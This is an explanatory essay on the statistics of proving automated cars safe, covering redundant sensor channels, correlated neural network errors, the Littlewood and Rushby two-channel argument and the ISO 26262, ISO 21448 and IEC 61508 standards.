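In Germany, 3,046 people died on the roads in 2019, or one for every 250 million kilometres driven. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing with 95% confidence that automated cars cause no more deaths per kilometre than this would take about 750 million kilometres without a death. They then estimated that testing the perception system alone would need 1.5 trillion labelled images in their most favourable case. This case assumes that the car must be ten times safer than a human driver, that perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk, and that one image every 10 metres is enough. If labelling each image takes five minutes at the German minimum wage, the labelling would cost about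 €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Several of these assumptions are rough, but their least favourable case needs about 15,000 times as many images.

### Testing two channels instead of the whole

If a system fails only when two channels fail together, and the channels fail independently, the tester can measure each channel's failure rate and multiply the two rates. Two such channels that each fail once in 10,000 cases fail together once in 100 million. Testing each channel takes tens of thousands of cases, compared with 300 million for testing the whole system directly.

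Either measurement could be wrong, so the confidence levels have to account for both. Showing each rate with 97.5% confidence leaves a total doubt of at most 5% and raises the number of cases needed per channel from 3/p to about 3.7/p. The table shows different ways to reach a joint failure rate of 1 in 100 million.

| First channel fails | Second channel fails | Cases to test the first | Cases to test the second |
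|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,700 | 370,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 370 | 3.7 million |

The saving in test cases is largest when the channels are equally reliable. If one channel fails in 1 of 100 cases, the other must fail in no more than 1 in a million, and showing this takes 100 times as many test cases as the equal pair needs. Making that channel 100 times as reliable may be harder than testing it. Adding a cheap, weak channel to a strong one therefore does little to strengthen the safety argument.

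Weast applies the multiplication to Mobileye's two separate channels. He puts a human driver's probability of causing an injury accident at 2 in 100,000 per hour of driving. If each channel fails at that rate, independently of the other, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 4 in 10 billion, 50,000 times lower than the human figure. He also suggests a target of 10,000 hours between failures for each channel, which would give 100 million hours between joint failures.

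Weast estimates that 100 cars could demonstrate one channel's target in a few months. At 97.5% confidence, each car would need to drive about 370 hours without a failure. Demonstrating 100 million hours directly with the same cars would take more than 300 years of continuous driving. But Weast assumes that the channels are independent and offers no measurement of their independence.

The calculation also depends on how long a failure lasts. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, but nobody notices a failed channel for 100 hours. The other channel then has 100 hours in which to fail, and joint failures occur about once in 500,000 hours instead of once in 100 million. A safety argument based on separate channels therefore needs evidence about the monitors that detect failures.

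This argument does not help with false alarms, because their rates add up under an any-of rule. If unnecessary braking must happen less than once in 10 million kilometres, each of two equal channels must cause it less than once in 20 million. Testing the channels separately would then take longer than testing the whole car.

### What a small correlation costs

By the earlier formula for the error correlation *r*, two channels that each fail with probability *p* fail together with probability

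p² + rp(1 − p)

The second term soon dominates when *p* is small. The table shows the result when each channel fails once in 10,000 cases.

| Error correlation | Both channels fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | Same |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 2 times as often |
| 0.001 | 1 in 9 million | 11 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 101 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |
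| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 | 6,000 times |

A correlation of 0.01, negligible in most statistical work, means here that when one channel fails, the other also fails about 1% of the time instead of 0.01%. To bring the joint failure rate back to 1 in 100 million, each channel would have to fail only about once in a million cases. Testing the channels separately would then take about a hundredth of the data needed to test the whole system, instead of about a ten-thousandth. In the last row, adding the second channel hardly reduces the failure rate.

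Showing that the correlation is low enough takes as much data as testing the whole system. Suppose an assessor collects cases on which channel A failed and runs channel B on them. The assessor needs 30,000 of these cases to show that B fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. Since A fails only once in 10,000 cases, finding 30,000 failures takes 300 million cases, the same number that a test of the whole system needs. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the statistical uncertainty of a measured correlation.

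An assessor could find failures faster by testing in difficult places, but would then have to correct for how rarely those places occur in normal driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that used this approach to justify a specific reduction in road testing.

### Training networks to fail on different cases

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how strongly the errors of real networks are correlated. They trained pairs of small image-recognition networks on two public collections, using handwritten letters from EMNIST and small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR10. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training images, design and method of setting starting values, and ran each arrangement ten times.

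| Pair | Correlation, letters | Accuracy, letters | Correlation, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Everything different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from using different training images. Changing the design or the starting values made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, the two networks are both wrong on about 6.5% of the letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

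Separating easy images from hard ones did not remove the correlation. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were, the correlation for the fully different pair fell to 0.27 for the most uncertain letters and 0.23 for the most uncertain photographs. In the most confident groups it was close to 1, so when one confident network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of these images may be mislabeled, in which case any good network would appear to fail on them. Any real errors among them are the worst kind for a safety argument, because neither network's confidence would reveal them.

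Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to remove the correlation by adding a training penalty that discouraged the two networks from giving the same wrong answer. With a mild penalty, the correlation for letters fell to about 0.5, and the pair's combined accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but lowered the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

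The strong penalty made the pair worse as a safety system. Two networks that are each wrong on 28% of letters would both be wrong on 7.8% even if their errors were independent. The networks in the ordinary pair are both wrong on only about 6.5%, although their errors have a correlation of 0.71. A builder who trains for low correlation should therefore judge the result by the joint failure rate.

Groups of five networks showed a similar pattern. With ordinary training, at least one network was right on 96% of letters, compared with almost 100% if their errors had been independent. A moderate penalty raised the figure to 97%, but a strong one lowered it to 93%. Another penalty, which targeted the correlation directly, made the correlation negative but improved the group's performance less.

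To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks 2D views of the same 3D digit from different angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.25 without special training, and the penalty again helped little. They concluded that the lowest correlations in their experiments would reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten.

These were small networks and simple images, and a camera and a lidar differ more than two views of a digit. Even so, the camera and lidar counts from nuScenes give a correlation of about 0.16 for objects within 10 metres. If that correlation also held for the rare misses of a finished car, testing the channels separately would reduce the test data needed only about sixfold. Nobody knows whether it would hold, because those detectors missed objects far more often than would be acceptable in a finished car, and the rare failures that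 remain after years of development may have different causes.

Some causes of several sensors failing together lie outside the sensors. Possenti and colleagues accept that sensor failures can reasonably be assumed independent in some isolated conditions, such as when sunlight blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar's distance measurements. They argue that this assumption can be wrong for calibration faults and for software faults that freeze or delay data before fusion. They do not measure how often such faults make several sensors fail together.

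A builder who knows about a shared cause can include it in the calculation. Werling and colleagues do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability attached to each link. In an invented example, heavy spray covers the road 1% of the time. Each of two channels fails once in 200 cases in spray and once in 20,000 otherwise, an average of about once in 10,000. If spray is the only shared cause, both channels fail together about once in 4 million cases, 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

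This calculation also shows where to test. Only several hundred cases in spray are needed to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 200 there, and those cases determine almost the whole result. But the method covers only the shared causes that the builder has thought of, and it still assumes that failures are independent within each condition.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was only required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor needs to shut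 down. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

For such a pair, the assessor estimates two different kinds of probability. For the complex channel, A, it is the probability of failing on a demand. For the simple channel, B, it is the probability that the channel contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The system then fails on a demand with a probability of at most

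P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

If B has no fault, it always shuts the reactor down, so the system can fail only if B has one. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does. Whether B has a fault was determined when engineers built it, so it doesn't depend on which demand occurs, even if a difficult demand makes A more likely to fail. Littlewood and Rushby can therefore multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B has a fault. They could not do the same with the failure probabilities of two complex channels, because the same demands may be difficult for both.

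The assessor still has to estimate both probabilities, and the estimates may be related. For example, a failure of A in testing may suggest that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby handle such doubts by adding a separate probability, C, that something common to both channels defeats them together. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, A fails once in 1,000 demands, and B has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault:

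0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

The system therefore fails at most about twice in 100,000 demands. Improving the channels soon stops helping. If both probabilities were 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. Littlewood and Rushby report that the recommended limit for British nuclear assessors is 1 in 100,000 for claims about common-cause faults, however good the evidence looks.

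They consider random testing practical for demonstrating failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. The evidence that B is free of faults comes mainly from mathematical proof and detailed analysis. They suggest probabilities of a fault between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but admit that nobody had experience making such estimates. If B fails even once in the final tests, the claim no longer holds and the engineers have to replace the channel.

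An assessor who has only a confidence level for each claim can "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a rule that Littlewood and Rushby cite from related work. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands and 90% sure that the probability of a fault in B is below 1 in 10,000. The doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

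Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement that B be perfect. They count a channel as "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is below some very small number, because a long run of successful tests can't distinguish a perfect channel from one that almost never fails. For a reactor with 100 demands in its lifetime, a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures. The idea is much harder to apply to cars, because a fleet of a million cars that each meet one emergency a year for ten years faces 10 million demands, and the same 99% chance then requires a rate of 1 in a billion.

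A neural network that detects pedestrians can only be the complex channel, because nobody can plausibly claim that it will never miss one. The simple channel might be a short program that brakes when lidar points show something solid within the car's stopping distance. Engineers could prove that the program does what they specified, but the lidar might still return no points from a dark or wet object. Littlewood and Rushby make the same distinction, and say that the match between a measured property and the real danger needs its own failure rate because it varies from case to case. That failure rate may be correlated with the network's.

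An Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997 shows how a component can work exactly as specified and still contribute to a system failure. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

In another case, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in 2005 for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer blocked its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them was still registered as working. This condition made the backup depend on the system it was meant to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added it to prevent false alarms.

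### What the standards ask for

Two standards cover most of this subject for cars. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 also covers systems that rely on complex sensors and algorithms and that can be dangerous even when nothing malfunctions. A broken camera cable falls under ISO 26262, while a network that runs without malfunctioning but doesn't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume falls under ISO 21448.

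ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Its 2018 edition lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements if two sufficiently independent parts can each meet it. The grades mainly determine how rigorously engineers must develop and check each part. They do not limit how often a detector may miss a pedestrian, so splitting a requirement does not justify multiplying two measured miss rates.

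IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses a *common-cause factor*, β, for the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. The joint failure probability is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

When failures are rare, β has almost the same effect as the error correlation, so at p = 0.0001 a β of 1% again makes joint failures about 100 times as frequent as they would be if failures were independent. Engineers estimate β for hardware by scoring features such as physical separation and differences in design, and often arrive at a few per cent. Gottschalk and colleagues' networks had correlations of 58% or more despite separate training data and designs, so a β estimated for hardware could be far too low for learned components.

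ISO 21448 shows how to calculate the distance over which a driver-assistance system must be tested. Betschinske and colleagues explain its example, an automatic braking system that might brake without a reason. The system may do this no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, and the required distance is calculated with the formula for a test without failures. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, and the example uses 67%. At that level, a system exactly at the limit would pass a third of the time. Raising the confidence level to 99% would make the test about four times as long.

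The standard also allows engineers to shorten the test because unnecessary braking doesn't always cause harm. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10 million kilometres, and 1 in 20 unnecessary brakings leads to a collision. One unnecessary braking in 500,000 kilometres is then acceptable, and at 95% confidence the test shrinks from 30 million kilometres to 1.5 million. Engineers need separate evidence for the factor of 20, which may change with the system's software.

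An annex to ISO 21448 permits separate test targets for redundant channels if engineers analyse whether the channels are independent and account for any shared failures. Betschinske and colleagues describe one statistical model for shared failures, the *beta-binomial* model, which lets the failure probability of all the sensors rise and fall together. They consider the approach useful mainly for parts of a system, because a second, fully independent channel for a complex function such as automatic braking is usually too expensive. They also warn that an assessor needs detailed knowledge of the system's design to find what the channels share.

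ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of both car standards to components that use AI. Following it can improve how a builder specifies, trains and checks a network, but the builder still has to measure whether two networks fail on the same cases.

Test distances remain a problem for self-driving cars. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which suggested that cars that let the driver look away need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. They point out that, for these cars, the calculation used for driver assistance would give a distance too long to drive. They reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including redundancy, simulation and tests of selected scenarios, and found none that could replace it completely.

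Some of the evidence can therefore come only after release, and ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep checking their risk estimates in operation. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 20,000 kilometres a year, would cover the 750 million kilometres needed for the German comparison in just under four years, if the software stayed the same and nobody died. Gottschalk and colleagues warn against relying on such experience instead of assessing the risk first, because the public would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.
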